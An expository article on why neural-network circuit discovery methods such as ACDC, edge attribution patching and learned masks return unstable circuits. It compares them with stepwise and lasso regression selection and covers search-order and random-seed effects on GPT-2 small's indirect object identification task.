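# Selection instability in circuit discovery, and how to report confidence in components

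## What does circuit discovery select, and how?

Circuit discovery is the search for the small set of parts in a trained neural network that are responsible for one behaviour, such as choosing the right name to finish a sentence. The search can return different parts even when the behaviour is the same. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) repeated the search with prompts redrawn at random from the same pool. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared only 56% of the connections that appeared in either. Researchers use circuits to explain how a model does something, and some would like to cite them in safety arguments, which are structured cases that an AI system is acceptably safe in a given use. Both uses assume that the parts found are responsible for the behaviour.

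### A language model as a graph

Most of this research studies transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. A standard formula turns these logits into probabilities. Each of the transformer's layers has several attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and an MLP block, a small network that processes each position separately.

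Heads and MLP blocks communicate through a running total, the residual stream. Each one reads the sum of everything that earlier parts have written and adds its own output. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write this as

$$y_i = f_i\Big(y_0 + \sum_{j<i} y_j\Big),$$

where $y_0$ is the encoded input text and $y_i$ is the output of part $i$. Because the input is a plain sum, an analyst can alter one term of it, what $j$ contributes to $i$, and leave all the others alone. That term is the edge from $j$ to $i$. The heads, the MLP blocks and the edges between them make up the computational graph, and a circuit is a subgraph of it. Anything in the graph that the analyst can keep or drop, edges included, counts here as a component.

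Circuit discovery is usually tested on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in it. Every head has three separate inputs (the query, key and value, which together determine which positions the head reads from and what it copies), and each of these receives one edge from the input text and one from every head and MLP block in the earlier layers. That comes to 31,320 edges into heads, plus 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the final output. Analysts can also draw the graph more finely, with a node for each neuron, each token position or each learned feature, so the list of candidates depends on which graph they choose.

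### The running example

The most widely used test behaviour is indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Given "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a bag to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". The usual measure of success is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 sentences of this type, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". Working by hand, Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, some steer attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

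To find out which components matter, the analyst needs a comparison in which the behaviour disappears and little else changes. Hence the pairing of clean and corrupted prompts:

- Clean: "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a bag to"
- Corrupted: "When John and Mary went to the shop, Sally gave a bag to"

The corrupted sentence has the same grammar and length, but nothing in it favors one of the first two names over the other. In the dataset that Hanna and colleagues built this way, the logit difference was 3.80 on clean prompts and 0.03 on corrupted ones.

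### Patching, ablation and faithfulness

Activation patching, the basic experiment, takes three runs of the model (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*). The analyst runs the clean prompt and stores every activation (the numbers that each component outputs), then does the same for the corrupted prompt. In the third run, the model processes the clean prompt again, but the analyst replaces one component's activation with its corrupted version. If the logit difference falls from 3.8 to, say, 2.5, that component was carrying something the model needed to pick "Mary". The analyst can also put one clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether that component is enough to bring back some of the behaviour.

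Patching is one way to ablate a component, or remove its contribution. The alternatives are to set its activation to zero or replace it with an average over many prompts. The choice matters, and researchers disagree about it. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results in practice, and suspected that later parts of the network rely on a component's average output as a constant. They instead averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because averaging over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice.

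Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, defend replacing activations with zeros because they think patching removes too little. They compared the activations along IOI edges before and after patching and got a cosine similarity of 0.996 (1 means the same direction), against 0.597 when the replacement came from an unrelated sentence. When they zeroed everything outside an IOI circuit that patching had found, the circuit chose the right name 51.6% of the time, which is about chance. The similarity figure is weaker evidence against patching than it seems, since the two prompts differ by design only in the words that decide the answer, and the small remaining difference is the information under study. The accuracy figure is stronger evidence. It shows that "responsible for the behaviour" has a meaning only relative to a kind of ablation, though it doesn't show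 that the circuit was wrong.

The same operation tests a whole circuit. The analyst ablates everything outside it, runs the clean prompts, and asks how much of the behaviour is left. This is the circuit's faithfulness, which Hanna and colleagues put on a common scale for different tasks:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

$m$ is the circuit's score on the task, and $b$ and $b'$ are the full model's scores on clean and corrupted prompts. With the IOI values above, a circuit reaches their 85% target at a logit difference of about 3.23. They looked for circuits that reach it with 1–2% of the edges.

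Another way to measure faithfulness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's. It is zero when the two assign every token the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more.

### Eliminating edges one at a time

No one can try every subset of 32,491 edges, so each discovery method takes a shortcut. The most literal one is ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), from Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. ACDC starts with the full graph $G$ as its working graph $H$ and moves from the output back towards the input. At each node it goes through the incoming edges in turn:

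1. Replace the edge's activation with its corrupted value, while all earlier deletions stay in force. Call the result $H_{\text{new}}$.
2. Compute the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of $H_{\text{new}}$, averaged over the prompts.
3. Delete the edge for good if the divergence has risen by less than a threshold $\tau$, that is, if $D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$. Otherwise put it back.

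A higher $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit. On a task in which GPT-2 small has to finish "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges. Step 1 tests each edge in a graph from which others have already been removed, so whether ACDC keeps an edge can depend on which edges it tested earlier. Conmy and colleagues treat the testing order as a setting. By default it runs from later layers to earlier ones and from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones.

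This testing is slow. Bhaskar and colleagues found that ACDC took 18,783 seconds (about 5.2 hours) to run on 200 IOI prompts with one high-end processor.

### Scoring and ranking

Edge attribution patching (EAP) took 21 seconds on the same prompts, because it estimates the effect of each swap instead of carrying it out. For an edge from $u$ to $v$ the score is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v L,$$

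where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $\nabla_v L$ is the slope of the loss $L$ (here, minus the logit difference) with respect to the input of $v$. In words: how far the activation would move, times how steeply the result responds to a small movement. Two forward passes and one backward pass through the network give a score to every edge at once.

EAP extrapolates in a straight line, so it is inaccurate wherever the response curves. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) compared EAP scores with the effects of actual patching and found a fairly weak relationship ($R^2 = 0.27$). EAP does especially badly on an edge whose response is flat at the clean prompt, because it scores that edge near zero even if the full swap would change the answer.

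EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues proposed, deals with that case by averaging the slope at several points on the way from the corrupted input to the clean one:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\Big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\Big)$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are the encoded clean and corrupted prompts, and $m = 5$ steps were enough. EAP-IG improved on EAP by a large margin on some tasks. When GPT-2 small had to predict a verb that agrees with "The keys on the cabinet", EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP gave too low a score to a crucial edge from the input text to the first MLP block. EAP-IG gave that edge a high score.

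To turn the scores into a circuit, the analyst chooses a number of edges, $n$, and a rule for selecting them. The simplest rule keeps the $n$ edges with the largest absolute scores, since a head that pushes against the right answer is also part of how the model behaves. Hanna and colleagues got more faithful circuits by starting from the output and repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that led into a node already in the circuit, until they had $n$ edges.

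### Learning a mask

Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, instead gives every edge a mask $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1 and tunes all the masks together. Edge $j \to i$ delivers $z_{ji}\,y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\,\tilde{y}_j$, where $\tilde{y}_j$ is the corrupted activation, so a mask of 1 leaves the edge intact and a mask of 0 patches it completely. Training holds the model's weights fixed and adjusts the masks to keep the KL divergence from the full model low, while a penalty pushes the share of open edges towards a target. Each training step also draws random noise. Most masks should end near 0 or 1, but not all do, so a final step rounds them. The program searches for the rounding threshold that gives the desired number of edges, which is usually between 0.2 and 0.8.

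DiscoGP, from Yu and colleagues, learns masks for individual weights as well as for edges, and masked parts contribute zero. Its training objective sums penalties for failing to reproduce the full model's answer, for leaving the rest of the network able to do the task without the circuit, and for circuit size. It rounds mask values at 0.5.

Tuning the edge masks jointly, as Edge Pruning does, seems to produce a circuit that matches the full model more closely. When each method kept about 3.4% of the edges on the 200 IOI prompts, the KL divergence was 0.25 for Edge Pruning, 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for EAP. Edge Pruning took 46 minutes.

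### From close scores to a changed circuit

These methods all estimate a continuous quantity for each edge, then convert it into a binary choice to include or exclude the edge.

| Method | Estimate of importance | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Rise in KL divergence when the edge goes, given earlier deletions | Threshold $\tau$ |
| EAP, EAP-IG | Change in activation times slope | The $n$ edges chosen by score |
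| Edge Pruning | Mask value after training | Rounding threshold, usually 0.2–0.8 |
| DiscoGP | Mask value | 0.5 |

Small changes in scores can lead the second stage to select a different circuit. Suppose the cut-off is 0.100 and edges A, B and C score 0.104, 0.102 and 0.099, so the circuit contains A and B. The analyst then repeats the analysis with a fresh sample of prompts and gets 0.103, 0.098 and 0.101. The circuit now contains A and C, although no score changed by more than 4%. Keeping the top two edges instead of using a cut-off would have produced the same switch.

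Changes of that size are common. Méloux and colleagues computed exact patching effects in GPT-2 small and found that an edge's effect varied across prompts with a standard deviation often close to half its mean. Averaging over 100 independent prompts still leaves a standard error of about 5% of the mean. How much this changes the circuit depends on how many edges score near the cut-off. In ACDC, a different decision on one edge also changes the graph used to test all later edges.

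### The Jaccard index

The usual measure of agreement between two circuits is the Jaccard index, or intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

$$J(E_1, E_2) = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

The index ranges from 0 for circuits with no edges in common to 1 for identical circuits. In the example above, {A, B} and {A, C} share one edge out of three, so the index is 0.33, even though each circuit contains half of the other's edges. The index is also lower than the shared fraction for larger circuits. Two circuits of 100 edges with 80 in common score 0.67. The 56% at the start of this section is a mean Jaccard index of 0.561, which for circuits of equal size means that each contains about 72% of the other's edges. This is far above chance, since two random sets of 1,000 edges from GPT-2 small would share about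 31 and score below 0.02.

The index counts every edge equally, so losing a marginal edge lowers it as much as losing one that the whole behaviour depends on. High overlap therefore doesn't guarantee that two circuits do the same job. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-made IOI circuit, and its faithfulness was 0%.

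## Why do stepwise and lasso selection change from sample to sample?

Statisticians faced unstable selection decades before anyone searched for circuits. A regression predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of predictors, and analysts with many candidate predictors often let a program choose which to keep. The program tends to choose different predictors when it is run on two samples from the same population. The causes are easier to see in a regression than in a neural network, because a regression can be small enough to work out by hand.

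### How the programs choose

A linear regression models the outcome as

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_p x_p + \varepsilon,$$

where the $\beta$s are coefficients and $\varepsilon$ is noise that no predictor explains. Least squares, the standard way to fit it, finds the coefficients that make the squared errors smallest. It almost never makes a coefficient exactly zero, so dropping predictors takes an extra rule. Most of the rules that Heinze, Wallisch and Dunkler (2018), in *Variable selection*, review use p-values. A predictor's p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if its true coefficient were zero.

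- **Forward selection** starts with no predictors. It adds the most significant one, refits the model, and repeats until no remaining candidate passes the chosen level, often 0.05.
- **Backward elimination** starts with all of them. It removes the least significant one, refits, and repeats until every remaining predictor passes.
- **Univariable selection** tests each predictor by itself and keeps all that pass. Heinze and colleagues advise against it.

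"Stepwise selection" covers the first two and their mixtures. The lasso instead builds the choice into the fitting. In the notation of Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, it solves

$$\hat\beta(\lambda) = \arg\min_\beta \; \lVert Y - X\beta \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert_1,$$

where $\lVert \beta \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute coefficients. The penalty charges $\lambda$ for every unit of coefficient, including the first. If moving a coefficient away from zero reduces the squared error at a slower rate than $\lambda$, the coefficient stays at exactly zero and the predictor is out. Ridge regression penalises the squared coefficients, so its charge fades to nothing near zero. It shrinks every coefficient but selects nothing.

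Except for univariable selection, these methods assess each predictor alongside others, and the result can depend heavily on which others are in the model. Heinze and colleagues fitted models of body fat in which the coefficient of weight was 0.42 when weight was the only predictor, 0.58 with height added, and −0.29 with abdomen circumference added instead. An early decision to include or drop one predictor can therefore change the evidence for every later decision.

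### Two predictors that do the same job

Suppose $y = 0.3x_1 + 0.3x_2 + \varepsilon$. Both predictors have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.95, the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance 1, and there are 100 cases.

With both predictors in the model, each coefficient has a standard error of about 0.32, which is larger than the true effect. We can't tell from the data how much of the effect belongs to each predictor, and usually neither coefficient is significant. Backward elimination removes the predictor that looks weaker. The remaining coefficient then reflects the effects of both predictors and rises to nearly 0.6, almost six standard errors from zero, so that predictor stays in the model. Forward selection starts with neither predictor and adds one. In almost every sample, both methods keep exactly one of the two.

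Which one they keep depends on which correlates better with $y$. If the analyst has scaled the predictors to the same length in the sample, the difference is

$$x_1^\top y - x_2^\top y = 0.3\,(x_1^\top x_1 - x_2^\top x_2) + (x_1 - x_2)^\top \varepsilon = (x_1 - x_2)^\top \varepsilon.$$

The true effects cancel and only noise is left, so each predictor is selected in half of all samples. Two samples yield the same predictor half the time, so the average Jaccard index is 0.5. An analyst who saw that each predictor appeared in only 50% of samples might discard both as unreliable, although one or the other appears every time. The choice hardly affects prediction, since leaving out either predictor raises the error variance by less than 1%.

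More data helps only if the method can keep both predictors. With about 900 cases, each predictor would be significant at the 5% level in four out of five samples. If the analyst has decided in advance to keep only one, the two remain equally likely to be chosen at any sample size.

The lasso does something similar. As the analyst lowers $\lambda$ from a high value, the predictor that correlates better with $y$ enters the model first, and the other enters only at a lower $\lambda$. *Comparing Variable Selection and Model Averaging Methods for Logistic Regression* (Sekulovski, Bartoš and colleagues, 2025) lists among the lasso's known weaknesses that it tends to keep one predictor from a strongly correlated group and discard the rest, even when the rest matter.

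### How much selection changes in practice

In *Bootstrap investigation of the stability of a Cox regression model*, Altman and Andersen (1989) studied a trial of the drug azathioprine in patients with primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease. The original analysis had used stepwise selection to choose from 17 candidate variables for a Cox model, which relates patients' characteristics to their risk of dying over time. Altman and Andersen repeated the selection on 100 bootstrap samples, which are new datasets of the same size drawn from the original with replacement. The variables chosen most often were the ones in the original model, and no other important variable turned up. However, the bootstrap intervals for patients' chances of surviving two years were markedly wider than those from the original model.

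How unstable a selection looks also depends on what the analyst counts. Suppose three strong predictors enter every model, while ten weak ones each have an independent 50% chance of being selected. The weak predictors allow 1,024 combinations, so 1,000 bootstrap samples would give roughly 640 different models. Counting distinct models would therefore make the selection look very unstable, even though the three strong predictors appear in every model. But someone who saw only one of those models could not tell which three of its predictors are always selected.

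Leo Breiman studied how instability affects prediction. He called a procedure stable if small changes in the data don't drastically change the equations it produces (*Better Subset Regression Using the Nonnegative Garrote*, 1995). He later traced the instability of subset selection to a jump in its coefficient estimates (*Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection*, 1996). When the predictors are uncorrelated and suitably scaled, the best subset of a given size keeps a least-squares estimate $\hat b$ unchanged if $|\hat b|$ reaches a cut-off $\lambda$ and otherwise sets it to zero. Ridge regression multiplies every estimate by $1/(1+\lambda)$. A tiny change that moves $|\hat b|$ across the cut-off therefore adds or removes a whole coefficient in subset selection but barely changes the ridge estimate.

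Breiman's simulations had 60 cases and 30 correlated predictors, about 20 of them with real effects, and he averaged the results over 500 repetitions. Each method produces a sequence of models of different sizes, and the analyst has to estimate which one predicts best. Breiman measured how much this increased prediction error compared with knowing the best model in the sequence. The increase was 10.5 for forward selection and 3.6 for ridge, on a scale where unavoidable noise contributes 60. In one dataset, he also left out each case in turn and used forward selection to build a six-variable model from the remaining 59. The 60 models fitted the data about equally well, but their true errors varied about ten times as much as their fit did.

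These figures measure lost accuracy, not how many variables changed, but they suggest that instability is a problem even for someone who only wants predictions. The more recent comparison by Sekulovski and colleagues also suggests this. In their preregistered test of 28 methods, which used simulations built on 11 real datasets, forward and backward selection did notably worse than the Bayesian and penalised methods, at least on datasets where no combination of predictors sorts the outcomes perfectly. On datasets where one does, the lasso was among the strongest methods.

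### What the theory permits

The lasso can recover the right variables under a condition that Zhao and Yu call irrepresentability. Let $C_{11}$ hold the correlations among the predictors that matter, $C_{21}$ the correlations between those that don't matter and those that do, and $\beta_{(1)}$ the nonzero coefficients. The condition is

$$\big| C_{21} C_{11}^{-1} \operatorname{sign}(\beta_{(1)}) \big| < 1$$

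for every irrelevant predictor. To check it, regress the irrelevant predictor on the relevant ones, flip the sign of each coefficient whose predictor has a negative true effect, and add them up. If the total reaches 1 in absolute value, the relevant predictors imitate the irrelevant one too well. With a fixed number of predictors, Zhao and Yu proved that the condition is almost exactly what the lasso needs to find the right variables as the data grows.

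In their smallest example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ matter and $x_3$ does not, but $x_3 = \tfrac23 x_1 + \tfrac23 x_2 + \tfrac13 e$, where $e$ is independent noise. If the true coefficients are 2 and 3, the sum is 4/3 and the condition fails. With 1,000 cases, the lasso added $x_3$ before either real predictor and never dropped it. It would make that mistake in practically every large sample, so its selection would be stable but wrong. If the true coefficients are −2 and 3, the sum is 0, and the lasso with a suitable penalty excludes $x_3$.

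Two predictors with equal effects pose a different problem, because the condition always holds for two predictors with a correlation below 1. With enough data and a suitable penalty, the lasso therefore keeps both.

With more variables, the condition becomes hard to meet. It is guaranteed to hold if no two predictors correlate above a level just under $1/(2q-1)$, where $q$ is the number of predictors that matter. For $q = 5$, that level is only 0.11. Zhao and Yu also drew random correlation matrices for 32 predictors. The condition held in 83% of them when 4 predictors mattered and in 1.3% when 16 did. These random matrices contain strong correlations, so the condition should hold more often in data with weaker ones.

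No sparse method can avoid instability entirely. In *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012) proved that a sparse algorithm cannot be uniformly stable, and that the lasso in particular is not. An algorithm is uniformly stable if removing any one case from any dataset changes its loss on any new case by no more than a bound that shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. An algorithm is sparse if, given two identical copies of a predictor, it can give one of them zero weight. The intuition is that when two predictors agree in every case but one, that case can decide which of them gets the weight. Removing it can then greatly change the prediction for a new case in which the two predictors differ widely.

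This is a worst-case theorem about prediction loss. It doesn't imply that the lasso's variable list will change much on an ordinary dataset, and the cirrhosis trial shows that a stepwise list can be quite stable.

### Why the numbers look too good after selection

Most analysts select variables and then report coefficients and p-values from the same data, as if they had chosen the model in advance. This makes the chosen variables look stronger than they are, because a variable is more likely to be chosen in samples where its estimated effect happens to be large. For example, a predictor with a true coefficient of 0.1 and a standard error of 0.1 is significant at the 5% level in about 17% of samples, and in those samples its estimated coefficient averages about 0.25.

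Selection also distorts the p-values. If an analyst tries 20 independent, useless predictors and keeps the best, there is a 64% chance that its p-value is below 0.05. Heinze and colleagues add that a p-value from a selected model only tests whether a variable matters given the others that the procedure happened to keep.

Large samples do not solve this, even with a consistent selection method, one that finds the right model with probability approaching 1 as the sample grows. Leeb and Pötscher (2005), in *Model Selection and Inference*, call it a myth that consistency eventually makes the selection step harmless. However large the sample, some effects are small enough that the procedure has a nearly even chance of selecting them, and for those effects the standard formulas remain wrong. In a later paper, Leeb and Pötscher warn that applying the usual theory after selection can lead to very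 misleading conclusions.

Circuits have the same problem. An edge near the cut-off is more likely to be included in the circuit when its score happens to be high on the sampled prompts, so its reported importance will be too high on average. A faithfulness score computed on the prompts used to choose the circuit is likely to be too favourable for the same reason.

### How far the comparison with circuits goes

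ACDC resembles backward elimination because it starts with all the edges and tests each one with the earlier removals in place. But backward elimination compares all remaining predictors before each removal and drops the weakest, whereas ACDC tests the edges in a fixed order. Its threshold $\tau$ is also a minimum effect size that doesn't depend on how precisely the prompts measure the effect.

EAP-IG is closest to univariable selection because it scores each edge separately and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The match is loose, since univariable selection tests each predictor without the others, while EAP-IG scores each edge within the complete network. Learned masks, as in Edge Pruning, resemble penalised regression because they balance fit against size for all edges together. Every local minimum of the lasso's objective is a global minimum. Mask training has no such guarantee and adds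 random noise, so two runs on identical prompts can end with different edges.

The comparison between regression and circuit discovery is weakest in the data, because a circuit analyst can intervene on individual edges. A regression has to separate the effects of weight and abdomen circumference using whatever variation the sample contains, since a doctor can't change a patient's weight while holding abdomen circumference fixed. A circuit analyst can patch one edge, leave its neighbour alone, and then patch both, so their separate effects are measurable even if the two edges carry almost identical signals on every prompt. Because every prompt allows a direct test of every edge, having 32,491 edges and only a few hundred prompts is less of a handicap than it would be in a regression.

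A network also has no measurement noise, since the same prompt with the same patch gives the same output, apart from rounding. The closest counterpart to the $\varepsilon$ that decided between $x_1$ and $x_2$ is the variation in an edge's effect from one prompt to the next. For a template task like IOI, the analyst can easily write thousands more prompts. The analyst can also test faithfulness on prompts that weren't used to select the circuit, where a medical researcher might need a new trial.

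The recovery theory applies less well to networks. Zhao and Yu assume that some coefficients are exactly zero, so there is a correct set of variables for the lasso to recover. In a network, nearly every edge may have some small effect, in which case having a nonzero effect doesn't distinguish the circuit's edges from the rest. Heinze and colleagues point out that many statisticians also doubt that a true model exists in medicine.

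The remaining sources of variation are the seeds and the analyst's choices, and using more prompts removes neither. The choice of method matters in regression too. Lima, Davies and colleagues ran ten automated selection methods, each tuned to minimise its prediction error, on one dataset with 408 subjects and 337 variables, and got markedly different results.

A toy network shows how the choice of method can decide the outcome even when the data has no randomness. Edges A and B each carry a signal of 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The output is their sum, capped at 1, so either edge alone is enough to produce an output of 1.

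- ACDC tests A first, sees no change in the output, and deletes it. Deleting B would now bring the output down to 0, so B stays. If ACDC tests B first, it keeps A.
- EAP takes the slope at the clean prompt. The output is capped there, so both edges score zero.
- EAP-IG with five steps finds a slope of 1 at the first two and 0 at the other three, if both signals grow in step with the input. Both edges score 0.4, and they pass or fail the cut-off together.
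- Edge Pruning can match the output with one edge open. If the size target leaves room for only one, the random noise in training may settle which.

In the regression example, redrawing the sample would reveal the problem, because the selection would switch between $x_1$ and $x_2$. Here, an analyst could run ACDC in its default order on a thousand redrawn sets of prompts and find the same edge every time.

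## How much does a circuit depend on search order and random seed?

ACDC would find the same edge a thousand times in that toy network because only the prompts changed between runs. If the analyst reverses the order in which the edges are tested, ACDC finds the other edge. Learned masks similarly depend on the random seed, the number that fixes all of a program's random draws. Neither the order nor the seed is a fact about the model, so a claim about the model shouldn't depend on them.

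### Two edges that can replace each other

The toy network's edges were exact substitutes, but ACDC makes the same arbitrary choice between close substitutes. In a hypothetical case with a threshold of $\tau = 0.02$, edges A and B are redundant, meaning that each can perform the other's function.

| Edges removed | KL divergence from the full model |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A | 0.005 |
| B | 0.008 |
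| A and B | 0.300 |

ACDC deletes whichever of A and B it tests first and keeps the other. If it tests A first, deleting A adds 0.005, but deleting B afterwards would add another 0.295, so it keeps B.

The two circuits have a Jaccard index of 0, although both reproduce the full model almost perfectly. If any one of ten edges could do this job, ACDC would keep whichever it tested last, and two runs with random orders would keep the same edge only one time in ten.

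When Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC, they built a one-layer transformer in which either of two heads was enough to produce the output. ACDC and a mask-learning method each found only one of the heads, and a gradient-based ranking found neither. In a separate experiment, on a small model that continues repeated text, they got better results by testing lower-numbered heads first, the reverse of their usual order.

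Search order can also change the circuit when no edge can replace another, so order dependence does not prove redundancy. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. Suppose three edges each shift the logits by the same amount in the same direction. If removing one edge gives a divergence of $c$, removing two gives $4c$ and removing three gives $9c$, so the successive increases are $c$, $3c$ and $5c$. With a threshold of $4c$ on each increase, ACDC deletes the first two edges it tests and keeps the third, though all three contribute equally.

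### Reordering the heads in ACDC

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, measured how much search order matters for IOI in GPT-2 small. They kept the order of layers, from last to first, but varied the order of heads within each layer. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and their numbering is arbitrary, so no order is more correct than another. They used a threshold of 0.00398 throughout and ran the test once with interchange ablation (another name for patching) and once with zero ablation.

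| | Interchange ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of edges in a circuit | 353 | 2,195 |
| Edges in every circuit | 174 | 302 |
| Edges in at least one circuit | 608 | 6,951 |
| Average accuracy | 90.75% | 87.5% |

Accuracy here is the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. The full model scores 100% because Chen and colleagues kept only the prompts it gets right.

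With interchange ablation, about half of the edges in an average circuit are found under every search order tested, compared with only 14% with zero ablation. The type of ablation may not fully explain this difference, because the circuits also differed sixfold in size at the same threshold. Both sets of shared edges are still far larger than expected by chance, since a few random circuits of these sizes would share about one edge or none.

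Chen and colleagues don't report how many orders they ran, which makes the table harder to interpret because each extra order can only shrink the common set and enlarge the union. They must have run at least four orders with zero ablation, because 6,649 edges appeared in some circuits but not all, and the average circuit contains only 1,893 of them. Another twenty orders might reduce the 174 common edges to 150 or to 50.

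Papers need to state the search order even when they use the default. Chen and colleagues describe the default as running from the lowest-numbered head upwards, while Conmy and colleagues report the opposite order for most of their experiments.

### Where the seed enters a learned mask

Edge Pruning and DiscoGP both start from random mask values and draw fresh noise at every training step. In DiscoGP, each edge has a trainable number $l_e$. At every step the program adds a new random number to it and opens the edge if the total is above zero. The random numbers come from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero (the logistic distribution), which makes the chance that the edge is open

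$$\Pr(\text{open}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-l_e}}.$$

An edge with $l_e = 0$ is therefore open in half of all steps.

When two edges are redundant, a small early lead can decide which one the circuit keeps. Suppose chance makes $l_A$ slightly larger than $l_B$. A is then open more often, and whenever it is open, B adds nothing to the result but still adds to the size penalty, so training lowers $l_B$. B is then less often open when A is closed, which makes A matter more, so training raises $l_A$. With another seed, B could get the early lead and be kept instead.

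### Twenty runs of DiscoGP

Chen and colleagues ran DiscoGP on IOI from 20 random initialisations, with masks on edges only. The circuits averaged 987 edges, about 3% of the network. They chose the right name 99.95% of the time on average, and the worst circuit did so 99.7% of the time. Of the 6,560 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 20 appeared in all 20.

Twenty out of 6,560 is 0.3%, which sounds as if the circuits have almost nothing in common. But the first two circuits shared 292 edges out of 1,576, a Jaccard index of 0.185. Two random circuits of the same sizes would share about 27 edges. The common set then shrank as Chen and colleagues added more runs:

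| Runs | Edges in all of them | Edges in at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 897 | 897 |
| 2 | 292 | 1,576 |
| 3 | 128 | 2,183 |
| 5 | 64 | 3,089 |
| 10 | 32 | 4,752 |
| 20 | 20 | 6,560 |

An intersection over many runs has to shrink faster than pairwise overlap, because a single miss is enough to exclude an edge. Let $p_e$ be the edge's inclusion frequency, the share of runs that select it. If the runs are independent, the expected number of edges common to $k$ runs is

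$$\sum_e p_e^{\,k}.$$

An edge with an inclusion frequency of 90% has an 81% chance of appearing in both of two runs, but only a 12% chance of appearing in all of twenty. An edge needs a frequency of about 97% to have an even chance of appearing in all twenty. Meanwhile, an edge with a frequency of only 5% has a 64% chance of appearing in at least one of the twenty runs, which is enough to put it in the union. As the number of runs grows, the intersection shrinks and the union expands, so the ratio of intersection to union falls even if the method is no less stable.

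The table also suggests that inclusion frequencies vary a lot. About a third of the first circuit's edges survived the second run. After the eighth run, 38 edges were left, whereas fewer than one would have been left if every edge had a one-in-three chance of surviving each run. The decline then slowed. Between the tenth run and the twentieth, the common set fell from 32 edges to 20, which implies an average inclusion frequency of around 95% for those edges. So there seems to be a small group of edges that nearly every run finds, and a much larger group that only some runs find. On average, an edge in the union appeared in only three of the 20 circuits.

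Chen and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake, in which an analyst compares two seeds, gets an index near 0.2 (well above chance), and takes this for stability without noticing how many other circuits would also work. The concern is fair, and they lowered the two-circuit index for IOI to 0.041 by penalising the reuse of edges. The two-run index better indicates how much the next run is likely to differ, while the twenty-run intersection is better for finding edges that the method almost never omits.

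The pattern also appears outside IOI. Chen and colleagues ran the same test on eight other sets of prompts, mostly about grammar, and the two-run index ranged from 0.197 to 0.264. In Pythia-160M, another small language model, 20 IOI circuits shared 50 edges out of 11,112. Those circuits were only 80% accurate, so they are weaker evidence that good circuits differ.

### Why the loss matters

Edge Pruning was much more consistent under its original training objective than under a task loss that Chen and colleagues also tried. The original objective is the KL divergence from the full model over every token in the vocabulary, whereas the task loss covers only the answer to the task.

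| Task | Loss | Lowest Jaccard index between two runs | Average edges | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Task | 0.064 | 320 | 98.65% |
| IOI | KL | 0.340 | 499 | 96.95% |
| Docstring | Task | 0.109 | 1,749 | 99.75% |
| Docstring | KL | 0.344 | 3,428 | 88.25% |

In the docstring task, the model has to complete a Python function's documentation with the right variable name. Chen and colleagues don't report the number of seeds for these runs either. The index in the table comes from the least similar pair, so it isn't directly comparable with DiscoGP's 0.185, which comes from a single pair.

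Fewer circuits satisfy a loss that constrains more of the model's output. Suppose edges A and B both raise "Mary" above "John", but B also keeps the probability of "the" at its value in the full model. Keeping either edge gives the same task loss, but keeping B gives a lower KL loss, so more seeds end with B when the search uses KL.

Although the KL loss gives more stable circuits, Chen and colleagues think it retains edges that preserve the model's output in general and have little to do with the task. If so, some of the stable edges in a KL circuit for IOI may play no part in choosing between the names. The KL circuits were also larger and less accurate on the task, especially for docstrings. Switching to the KL loss for stability partly changes the question to which edges reproduce everything the model predicts on these prompts.

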